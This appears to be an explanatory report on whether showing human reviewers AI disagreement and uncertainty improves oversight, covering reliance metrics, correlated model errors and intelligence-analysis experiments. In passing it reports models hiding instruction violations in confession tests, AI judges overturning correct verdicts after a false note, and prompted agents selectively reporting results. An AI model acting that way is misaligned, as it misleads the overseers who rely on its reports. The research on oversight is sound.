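# Whether AI dissent reports improve human oversight decisions

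## What an AI dissent report is and how its effect is measured

An AI dissent report is an output that shows a human reviewer where AI systems, or parts of one system, disagree and how uncertain they are. The reviewer is the person who must accept, reject or correct what an AI system produced, such as a doctor considering a suggested diagnosis or a programmer considering a suggested code change. The term describes a family of outputs rather than an established product, though developers already ship several that fit it. Whether these outputs make reviewers better at catching errors has to be measured separately, and with some care.

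For example, an insurance clerk might have to approve an AI system's answer that a policy covers a burst pipe. At first the clerk sees only the answer. Then the clerk sees the same answer with a note that one of three models found the damage excluded and that the system's confidence in its answer is 70%. The note tells the clerk more about the system, but it helps the clerk judge the claim only if such notes appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

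The note combines surfaced disagreement with graded uncertainty, and either can occur without the other. Surfaced disagreement gives the clerk a rival answer and so something definite to check, in this case the exclusion clause. It doesn't show how likely each answer is to be right, since a two-to-one split does not mean that the majority is right two times in three. Graded uncertainty gives those odds without showing the clerk where to look. It can be present even when the models agree, as when three models all answer "covered" with only 70% confidence each.

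*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores two properties of confidence figures separately. The first is calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match results, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The second is whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures. A system that is right on 70% of claims and gives each one 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help a reviewer decide which claims to reopen.

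### Where dissent comes from

The most familiar source of dissent reports is a panel of different models. Model Council, a mode of the research agent in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, runs a question through GPT and Claude models at the same time, keeps each full report, and adds a summary of where the models agree, where they diverge and what only one of them contributes. *The Star Chamber* does much the same with code reviews from several providers. Using several models does not by itself produce a dissent report. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) describes a companion feature, Critique, in which Claude reviews a response that ChatGPT drafted. The user may never learn of a dispute that the two models settle during that review.

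A single model can also contradict itself from one run to the next, because its output is partly random. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with a consistency score. They run a task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, and compute (2*p* − 1)². Four successes in five runs give 0.36, and an even split gives zero. On a yes-or-no question, four failures in five runs also give 0.36, and five failures give a perfect 1, the same score as five successes. Repeated runs can therefore show that a model's answers vary, but not which answer is right.

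Dissent can also arise between components of one system. A system that values used cars may estimate one price from the photographs and another from the technical specifications, then merge them into a single recommendation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people see the separate estimates.

In all these cases the disagreement is authentic, meaning that some model or component actually produced the other answer. In assigned dissent, by contrast, a critic objects because a role or a prompt requires it. The prompt in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) has a language model identify the job applicant a group currently favours, pick a rival, and give strong reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words, without inventing facts. Duke University's *Using an AI Council to Improve Reasoning Verification and Decision Making*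 (2026) recommends giving AI several roles, including a skeptic and a citation checker, in the hope that the resulting disagreement will help people judge better.

Using software to write the objection spares a human colleague an awkward job. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people told to play devil's advocate struggled to argue points they did not believe, and argued them superficially. But an assigned objection is made whether or not the answer is wrong, so its presence is not evidence of an error, and the reviewer has to judge its content.

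Finally, a model can report doubts about its own answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces a separate "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties or hard judgement calls. During training, the confession is rewarded only for honesty and cannot lower the reward for the main answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. Almost all of these misses came from confusion, for instance when the model failed to detect its own mistake. This limits how much confessions can help reviewers, because honest mistakes are a large part of what reviewers need to catch.

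### Keeping the minority view

Engineers usually remove disagreement between models by having them vote or by averaging their outputs, so the user sees one answer. In *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI*, Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2025) propose a framework for medicine that instead keeps the minority outputs and labels each with its origin, such as the population the model was trained on.

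The example used to illustrate MEDLEY is a 45-year-old man of Middle Eastern origin with chest pain, fatigue and intermittent fever. Four models propose four diagnoses: viral myocarditis, pericarditis, an anxiety disorder and Familial Mediterranean Fever, an inherited disease that only the regionally trained model suggests. A vote could easily discard that last suggestion, but MEDLEY passes it to the doctor with a note on where it came from.

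The team also built a demonstrator with more than 30 language models. It labels a diagnosis "primary" if at least 30% of the models give it, "alternative" at 10 to 29%, and "minority" below 10%. With 30 models, a minority diagnosis is one that only one or two models proposed. Some of these will be rare diseases and some will be fabrications, which the framework treats as provisional hypotheses for the doctor to verify. Every case was synthetic, and the team presents the system as an illustration of the mechanics, not as a validated clinical tool. MEDLEY therefore shows that software can produce such a report, but leaves open whether reading one improves a doctor's decisions.

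### Two rival hypotheses

Dissent reports may improve oversight by directing reviewers' attention. Reviewers cannot work through every answer from scratch, and an answer alone gives them no basis for checking one case more closely than another. Mishra and colleagues argue that a useful cue must vary from case to case, because a person who always receives the same kind of output cannot tell when to follow it and when to override it. Dissent meets this condition because models disagree on some cases and not others. If they disagree more often when the answer is wrong, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each disputed case and one minute on each of the others should catch more errors in a working day than one who gives every case equal time. Seeing a rival answer may also make reviewers less attached to the first one. The idea predates AI, as US intelligence agencies have long printed dissenting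 footnotes in their joint estimates.

The sceptical hypothesis is that dissent is mostly noise. Reviewers still have to spend time reading every objection, including objections to correct answers. Those who see many objections may become suspicious of everything, and then they catch more errors only by rejecting more good work.

Extra detail can also make AI overseers more suspicious without improving their error detection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. Each recommendation came with an account of the recommender's own checking, which varied in detail. The overseers caught nearly every error at every level of detail. In the most susceptible model, however, the rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew longer,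 while the rate barely changed in two frontier models. The result does not transfer directly to people looking for hidden errors, because the overseers were AI models and the evidence against each bad recommendation was always visible.

Dissent reports can also mislead reviewers when no model dissents. A reviewer who learns to treat dissent as a warning may come to treat its absence as a sign that the answer is right. But models can make correlated errors, meaning that they make mistakes on the same cases, and so agree on a wrong answer. The reviewer may then trust that answer more than if it had come from a single model.

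Both hypotheses could be true, because the same display could help reviewers catch errors the models disagree about and make them more likely to miss errors the models share.

### Counting what the reviewer does

A yes-or-no review of an AI's advice has four possible outcomes. The reviewer can follow right advice (correct adherence), reject wrong advice (corrective override), follow wrong advice (over-reliance), or reject right advice (under-reliance). Discrimination is the reviewer's ability to tell right advice from wrong, which is different from how often they follow advice overall.

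How often a reviewer follows the AI is, by itself, a poor measure of decision quality. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a system is right on seven answers out of ten and a reviewer follows seven out of ten. The reviewer's score can range from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven answers the reviewer follows.

Accuracy by itself can also mislead. Suppose an AI system gives 400 yes-or-no answers, 300 of them right. A reviewer who sees only the answers follows 70% of the right ones and overrides 40% of the wrong ones. That makes 210 + 40 = 250 correct decisions, or 62.5%. With a new display, the reviewer follows 80% of the right answers and overrides 30% of the wrong ones, which makes 240 + 30 = 270 correct decisions, or 67.5%. Accuracy rose by five percentage points, but the reviewer caught ten fewer errors.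 The last column of the table shows a different display that reaches the same accuracy with the reviewer catching more errors.

| | Answer alone | New display | Error-catching display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 300) | 210 | 240 | 210 |
| Right answers rejected | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Wrong answers overridden (of 100) | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong answers followed | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| Final accuracy | 62.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |

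A study that reported only accuracy would show the two displays as equal, although the reviewer misses 70 errors with one and 40 with the other. With the answer alone, the reviewer followed 70% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. With the new display, those figures rose to 80% and 70%, so the gap stayed at ten points and the reviewer was no better at telling when the AI was wrong. The new display helped only because the AI is right three times in four, so following it more often raises accuracy. Mishra and colleagues found nearly this pattern in their used-car experiment.

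Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, expresses the same distinction as two numbers. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is *z*(share of right answers followed) − *z*(share of wrong answers followed), where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A *d′* of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In the example, *d′* is 0.27 with the answer alone, 0.32 with the new display and 0.78 with the error-catching one. Response bias, written *c*, is minus half the sum of the same two *z* values, and in the convention of *Beyond AI advice* (2026) a negative value means a general tendency to accept. The new display moves *c* from −0.39 to −0.68 but barely changes *d′*, so nearly all of its effect is on the reviewer's willingness to accept answers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures of accuracy and agreement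 miss this kind of shift.

A reviewer who approved all 400 answers unread would score 75%, higher than any column in the table, but would catch no errors. Human review raises accuracy above the AI's own only when reviewers reject more wrong answers than right ones, and here they never do. Accuracy also counts a missed error and a needless rejection equally. The new display gains five points because it leads to thirty fewer needless rejections and only ten more missed errors. If a missed error does more than three times as much harm as a needless rejection, as it surely does in much safety work, the display has made matters worse.

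The rival hypotheses predict different changes in these counts. If dissent directs attention to errors, corrective overrides should rise while correct adherence holds steady. Blanket distrust would also raise corrective overrides, but it would lower correct adherence. If reviewers treat unanimity as proof, they will follow more right answers and more wrong ones on the unanimous cases, and an experimenter has to count those cases separately to detect this.

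A dissent report may also contain nothing useful. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) addresses this by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It separates the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to tell cases apart. If even the rational decision-maker gains nothing from the dissent, the report is at fault. If only real reviewers fail to gain, the report contained useful information that they could not use, and the problem needs a different fix.

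Studies do not always collect the data these comparisons need. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies selected because they measured appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Sixteen reported final accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. In 20 studies, participants decided alone, saw the AI's advice and then decided again, a procedure that can distinguish people persuaded by the advice from those who already agreed with it. But as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the AI's answer appears, and a first guess may anchor the second. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were also lay people or crowd workers rather than working reviewers, and they may lack the knowledge to tell a sound objection from a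 bad one.

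## When disagreement and stated doubt point to an error

How much a dissent report can help depends first on how often dissent and error coincide. Real reviewers can do no better than a reader who knows those frequencies exactly and always acts on them correctly. The arithmetic for that reader is simple when advisers err independently, but it changes a great deal when they don't.

### Independent advisers

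Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, describes a panel of *K* advisers who answer the same yes-or-no question. Each adviser is independently right with probability *p*, which is above one half, and wrong with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. The panel is unanimous only if all the advisers are right, which has probability *p*ᴷ, or all are wrong, which has probability *q*ᴷ. The chance of at least one dissent is therefore 1 − *p*ᴷ − *q*ᴷ.

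If three advisers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they are all right in 72.9% of cases and all wrong in 0.1%. In the other 27%, one of them dissents. The majority is wrong when exactly two advisers err (3 × 0.9 × 0.1², or 2.7% of cases) or when all three do (0.1%), so 27 of every 28 majority errors, about 96%, include a dissent. A reviewer who checked only the split cases would look at about a quarter of the work and find nearly all of the majority's mistakes.

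Most of those checks would still turn up nothing, because the majority is right in 90% of split cases. This matches the accuracy of a single adviser because, in a two-to-one vote, one vote on each side cancels out and a single adviser's opinion remains. More generally, the odds that the majority is right are *p*/*q* raised to the power of its margin in votes, where *p* is the chance that an adviser is right and *q* the chance that it is wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right in 94% of cases overall, but in only 84.5% of cases where the vote is 8 to 6. A report that flags only "some disagreement" leaves out the margin needed to estimate these odds.

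The loss is worse on large panels, where some disagreement is almost inevitable. Sasahara and colleagues count a panel as split only when each side has at least two votes. Even by that standard, 20 advisers who are each 90% accurate split about 61% of the time. Their majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, so nearly every answer flagged because of a split would be correct.

### The cost of checking

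Whether a 10% chance of error justifies a check depends on how long the check takes and how much harm the error would do. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes an AI reviewer checking a one-page brief that contains nine financial figures. According to the reviewer's prompt, each lookup takes 3 minutes and an error that reaches the client loses 10 hours. A full check takes 27 minutes, while skipping it loses, on average, 600 minutes times the chance of an error. Checking therefore saves time only when that chance is above 27/600, or 4.5%. Lijo stipulated these times and did not measure them on people, and the rule assumes that a full check finds every error, but anyone who can estimate the two times can apply it.

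By this rule the perfect reader should check the three-adviser panel's split cases, where the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and accept the unanimous ones, where it is wrong 0.14% of the time. That advice holds only if the advisers' errors are independent. Suppose instead that all three advisers repeat one adviser's answer in 56% of cases and vote independently in the rest. Each is still right 90% of the time, but the correlation between any two advisers' errors is now 0.56, where 0 means no association and 1 means they always err together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.56 among three leading models.

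| Per 1,000 cases, three advisers each right 90% of the time | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a dissent | 270 | 119 |
| Majority errors with a dissent | 27 | 12 |
| Majority errors with no dissent | 1 | 56 |
| Error rate in split cases | 10% | 10% |
| Error rate in unanimous cases | 0.14% | 6.4% |
| Minutes lost if nobody checks anything | 16,800 | 41,000 |
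| Minutes lost if the reviewer checks only split cases | 7,900 | 37,100 |
| Minutes lost if the reviewer checks everything | 27,000 | 27,000 |

With correlated errors, dissent accompanies only 17% of the majority's mistakes. A dissent still means a 10% chance of error, so a reviewer is right to treat it as a warning. The problem is the unanimous cases, whose error rate has risen above the 4.5% break-even point. Checking only the split cases was the most efficient policy with independent advisers, but now it is more efficient to check everything, so the report no longer saves any time.

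The votes give some hint of which column applies. If a panel splits less often than independence predicts, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal advisers, its members probably share errors. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a "dissent deficit". Auditing unanimous cases is more direct, and a team that never does so has no basis for accepting them without review. By Lijo's calculation, about 67 audits in a row without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 4.5%.

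False reassurance also tends to do more harm than false alarm. In Lijo's model of checking, someone who underestimates a high error rate tenfold loses nearly five times as much time as someone who overestimates it tenfold. A small experiment with an AI reviewer showed the same danger. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, no wrong number reached the client in 40 briefs. When the prompt gave 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs and let a wrong number through in 9 of the 40.

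### How often current models err together

The 0.56 figure comes from three models made by different companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Hossain and colleagues had each model pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set that includes the correct choices. The models were 91% to 93% accurate. When one erred, another made the same error 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote was 93.3% accurate, barely better than the models on their own.

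Those averages also imply that the three models disagreed on about one pair in ten, and that the majority was wrong in roughly a quarter of those cases. When all three agreed, they were wrong about 5% of the time. A dissent report would therefore have been a good warning, better than in the simple model above, but it would have accompanied only 30% to 40% of the majority's errors. These rough estimates rest on just 27 majority errors, so the shares could easily be different on another test.

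A larger panel has the opposite problem, because its dissent flags most errors but also many correct answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The models agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. At least one model dissented on the other 681 pairs, which contained about 90% of the majority's errors. But a reviewer who checked every pair with dissent would have had to check all 681, and the majority was right on 63% of them.

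Some of these errors are also debatable. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct and deliberately included many pairs on which the annotators disagreed. On those pairs, a dissenting model may have given the same answer as a sizeable minority of them.

Both studies summarise how much independent information a panel provides as an effective number of votes, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of models and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine models amount to 2.2 independent votes, and the three models from different companies amount to 1.4. The effective number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, however many models join. At Kohli's correlation of 0.39, even a hundred similar models would amount to fewer than 2.6 votes.

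Models share errors on quite different kinds of task. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. The models in that study were older, but there is little sign that better models share fewer errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

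Later evidence on whether models from different developers make different errors is less clear. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found that errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. A second opinion from another company's model may therefore add less than expected. The correlation was only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, whose developers publish the model files. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so many of their dissents would be mistaken.

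### Whose dissent is worth reading

A developer can assess an adviser's dissents by checking who was right in past disagreements. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) did this for models that judge whether a database query answers a user's question. A stronger and a weaker judge disagreed on 154 cases, and the stronger one was right on 142 of them. A reviewer who saw the weaker judge's objections would have learned almost nothing from them. The paper recommends leaving out such a judge and keeping one whose disagreements split more evenly, such as 12 to 7, because those cases are probably hard.

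With at least three competent judges, the same team got useful results by accepting unanimous verdicts and sending every split to a person, which left about 10% of cases for people to review. On the other 90%, chance-corrected agreement with the reference labels was 0.79, compared with 0.73 when the majority decided every case. The gain came from setting aside the cases the judges disagreed about, not from better judging. Of the measurements here, this comes closest to the hopeful account of dissent reports, but it doesn't cover what human reviewers would decide.

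A weak member can also pull a vote's accuracy below that of the best adviser. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, used three models to classify why AI judges had changed their verdicts. One of the three performed no better than chance. The majority matched human labels in 74.2% of 97 cases, while the best model matched them in 77.3%. That gap is only three cases and would prove little by itself, but larger tests show the same pattern. On a second set of sentence pairs, Kohli's panel scored 77.7%, while its best member scored 84.2%. A vote of 15 models on Colombian law scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best of them.

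Majority voting among models sometimes works well. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a three-model majority caught more content that broke a platform's rules and raised fewer false alarms than single models typically did. Its quality came close to that of one review by a trained human moderator. The models made different mistakes often enough for the majority to correct them.

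The Colombian test also provides the best argument for showing people the minority view. The majority of the 15 models was right on only 84.3% of the questions, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. So in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong, some model had given the right answer, which the vote discarded and a dissent report would have kept.

The votes alone do not contain enough information to identify which dissenting model is right. Kohli tried established methods of weighting votes by each model's reliability, and they closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even with access to the correct answers. A reviewer needs information from outside the panel, such as the text of the statute or professional knowledge.

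### Disagreement without a mistake

Every disagreement discussed so far has been about a question with a right answer. In data analysis, however, advisers can disagree even when none of them has made an identifiable mistake. A researcher studying whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state has to choose which countries to include, what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit, and several choices may be defensible.

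In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data on this and three other disputed questions. The agents differed only in a short paragraph stating a prior belief, for instance that immigration strengthens or weakens support for welfare. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite effects, and the gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap among human research teams that had analysed the same data.

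Careful review did not resolve the conflict. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reports, and reports on each side passed at similar rates. A majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40 reports, although the experts agreed with one another only modestly and worked from summaries of the analyses.

A further test shows why a report can pass review and still be wrong. The researchers shuffled the immigration data to remove any real link to welfare attitudes. The agents still reported effects in the direction of their assigned beliefs, and these reports had passed the same review. The agents erred by selecting one result out of a hundred, which a reader of the final report could not see.

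Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found much the same across 4,946 runs on three datasets, even though they told every analyst which quantity to estimate. An AI auditor passed 3,303 of the runs. In those, the share supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between analysts given the most sceptical instructions and those told most strongly to seek confirmation. The confirmation-seeking instructions openly encouraged analysts to search for a favourable result, so this gap overstates how far ordinary analysts would diverge. The belief paragraphs in Miao and colleagues' experiment contained no such encouragement.

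When agents with assigned beliefs disagree, a reviewer has a reason, possibly a very good one, to doubt that the data settle the question. The disagreement is a poor guide to which report contains a mistake. It is also easy to manufacture, since whoever writes the prompts can make a panel split or agree. Two opposing reports from such agents show that both conclusions are reachable, but not how often an agent without those instructions would reach either one.

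In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms from peer reviews of 82 papers. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had raised. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore brought in new objections, but each additional one contributed fewer, because pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers.

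Kim and colleagues also tested AI meta-reviewers, which judge the criticisms in place of the experts. In one failure, a meta-reviewer predicted that the experts would disagree, but they did not. Predicting where people will disagree is a different task from recording where models disagreed. A dissent report that presents such a prediction as actual disagreement could send reviewers to cases that no expert disputes.

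### What a single model reveals about its own doubts

Because running several models costs money, a developer may prefer to run one model several times. Sasahara and colleagues point out that the jury arithmetic applies almost exactly to repeated runs, because separate runs on the same question are independent draws. But *p* is now the model's success rate on that question, which can be below one half. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, its runs will disagree in 41% of five-run samples. The rate of disagreement is the same for a model that gets the question right 10% of the time, but then the majority is nearly always wrong. Runs can also agree on a wrong answer, which gives the reviewer no warning.

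Variation between runs is common even in strong models. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task, with the randomness setting at zero wherever the developer allowed it. All 15 had low consistency scores, and models that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Asking a model how confident it is gives a graded signal from one run. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well. To test whether confidence separates successes from failures, the researchers compared every success with every failure and counted how often the success had the higher confidence. Guessing would score 50%. Scores had generally improved on simulated customer-service tasks but not on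 GAIA, a test of web research and multi-step reasoning, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

A reviewer deciding which answers to check needs a way to separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration alone does not provide this, and the results on GAIA show no improvement in it. The customer-service result is more encouraging, but it comes from only 26 tasks.

Models' reports of their own misconduct are similarly hard to interpret. OpenAI's tests found unconfessed violations in 4.4% of all cases, including those in which the model did confess. A reviewer deciding whether to trust a report of no violations needs the rate among such reports only, which must be higher. If the model had confessed in half of the cases, for example, the rate would be 8.8%. Ordinary work should contain fewer violations than those tests did.

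A model's final answer can also leave out a doubt that appears in its work. Brown and colleagues gave AI judges tools to inspect an agent's completed work, along with a false note that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. In 67% and 75% of these reversals for two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion, and then gave the verdict in the note. These shares are approximate because the reversals were classified by a three-model vote that matched human labels 74.2% of the time.

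A reviewer in such a case could find the contradiction by reading the judge's working, but would have no reason to doubt the verdict if they saw nothing else. Several judges who read the same false note might also all reach the wrong verdict, and their agreement would then hide the error. Telling a judge not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced the harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected, from 30% to 12%.

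Even an explicit statement of doubt may not affect what a model does. In one version of Lijo's experiment, the prompt gave the false 3% error rate but told the AI reviewer to treat such claims as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

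## Experiments on structured analytic techniques in intelligence work

A dissent that coincides with an error helps only if its reader reaches a better judgement. Intelligence agencies have long faced a similar problem in getting analysts who favour one explanation to take rival ones seriously. Their main answer has been structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. Several of these techniques give the analyst a list of alternative answers and the evidence that bears on each, which is much the same material as a dissent report gives a reviewer.

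Until 2001, these techniques were mostly optional for analysts. Official reviews followed the September 11 attacks and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, both of which critics blamed partly on intelligence failures. A 2004 US law then required agencies to use structured techniques, as Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami recount in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (2018). Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms.

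Intelligence agencies adopted most of the techniques because they looked sensible, and tested few of them. A 2009 US government handbook called one technique "highly effective" for large amounts of data but cited no evidence. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) found that agencies had made little effort to check whether the techniques improved analysis. Checking is difficult partly because agencies grade a sample of their reports for quality but, as Artner and colleagues note, not for accuracy.

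### How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

The technique that the handbook praised is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, or ACH, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised. Suppose an analyst has to explain why a country has moved troops to its border. ACH has eight steps:

1. List every plausible hypothesis, such as an exercise, a bluff or a planned invasion.
2. List the evidence, including anything conspicuously absent, such as field hospitals.
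3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Go along one row at a time and rate how well that evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that fits every hypothesis, since it cannot separate them, and reconsider the hypotheses.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is provisionally the most likely.
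6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical pieces of evidence were wrong or had another explanation.
7. Report the conclusion, with the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

Heuer wanted to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. An analyst who works row by row has to compare each piece of evidence with every hypothesis, and so cannot simply collect support for one.

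The fifth step has a serious flaw, which Mandel and colleagues illustrate with two hypotheses and five pieces of evidence.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the five pieces of evidence | 2, 2, 2, 2, −2 | 0, 0, 1, 0, −1 |
| ACH score (negative ratings only) | −2 | −1 |
| Sum of all ratings | 6 | 0 |

Four pieces of evidence strongly support A and almost nothing supports B, but ACH ranks B first because the single piece of evidence against it is weaker. Calculating with probabilities reverses the order. Suppose the ratings from −2 to 2 mean that the evidence would appear 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time if the hypothesis were true. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the chance of seeing all five is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 0.066, under A and 0.5³ × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.026, under B. If the hypotheses also started out equally likely, A is now 2.5 times as likely as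 B.

The rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. Mandel and colleagues object that Popper was writing about universal claims, such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes. Intelligence questions are usually about particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon. Almost no single fact would rule that out, but supporting facts make it more likely.

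The scores also depend on how readily an analyst gives a −2. In another of the paper's examples, three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence count mildly against A and that three pieces count more strongly against B. All of them score A at −5. The one who gives −2 freely scores B at −6, the next scores it at −5, and the one who gives −2 sparingly scores it at −3. The first therefore ranks A ahead, the second has a tie and the third ranks B ahead, though they agree about the evidence. (The paper states the first and third rankings the wrong way round.)

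### A trial with 50 analysts

Mandel and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half received their organisation's half-day ACH training and then used the method on a test case. The other half worked in any way they liked and had the training afterwards. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same analysts' written working.

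In the fictitious case, a man came from one of four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of a region's population. The analysts knew 12 facts about him, such as that he was under 40 and employed. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. They gave a probability for each tribe and rated how useful each fact was. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. They were 8% for the Acanda, 15% for the Bango, 46% for the Conda and 31% for the Dengo.

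| | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 relevant facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Took the sizes of the tribes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Analysts using ACH overlooked fewer facts and were much better at recognising which ones helped to identify the man's tribe, but their answers were no better. Their mean absolute error, the average gap between their probabilities and the correct ones, was slightly larger with ACH. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that ACH does harm. The 95% confidence interval runs from an error 0.02 lower with ACH to one 0.11 higher, which makes a substantial benefit on this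 task unlikely.

In the group with no set method, analysts who judged the usefulness of the facts well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, but in the ACH group the two were almost unrelated. Mandel and colleagues suggest that going through the evidence row by row teaches analysts which facts matter but gives them only a crude sum for combining those facts. They had not predicted the difference between the groups and say that it needs replication.

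The flaw in the fifth step cannot explain most of the result, because the analysts' written working shows that only five of the 25 using ACH followed that step and counted just the evidence against each tribe. Nineteen weighed evidence on both sides, which is more sensible. Neglecting the tribes' sizes probably did more damage. ACH has no step for considering how common each possibility was to begin with, which changes the answer here. Bayes' theorem applied to the 12 facts alone makes the Acanda the most likely tribe, at 36%, with the Conda at 33%. But the Acanda are only 5% of the population, and they fall to last place when the calculation includes the tribes' sizes.

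Only one of the 25 analysts in the ACH group scored the evidence consistently from row to row, and nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. In the other group, all 16 analysts whose working could be checked reached a conclusion that matched it. A carefully completed matrix is therefore weak evidence that the analyst used it to decide.

The four probabilities in the table should add up to 100%, because the man belongs to exactly one tribe, but their totals are too high. When the analysts judged only whether he came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two answers added up to nearly 100%. People tend to give a possibility more total probability when they see it split into parts, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. Any display that lists alternatives may cause the same error. For example, a doctor who sees four rival diagnoses from a panel of models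 may judge each of them too likely.

The trial has important limits. It used one invented case, so the researchers compared the analysts' answers with a calculation rather than with real outcomes. That calculation assumes that the 12 facts are independent within each tribe. The analysts all came from one organisation and averaged 14 months' experience. Because the case supplied all four hypotheses, the trial did not test whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss.

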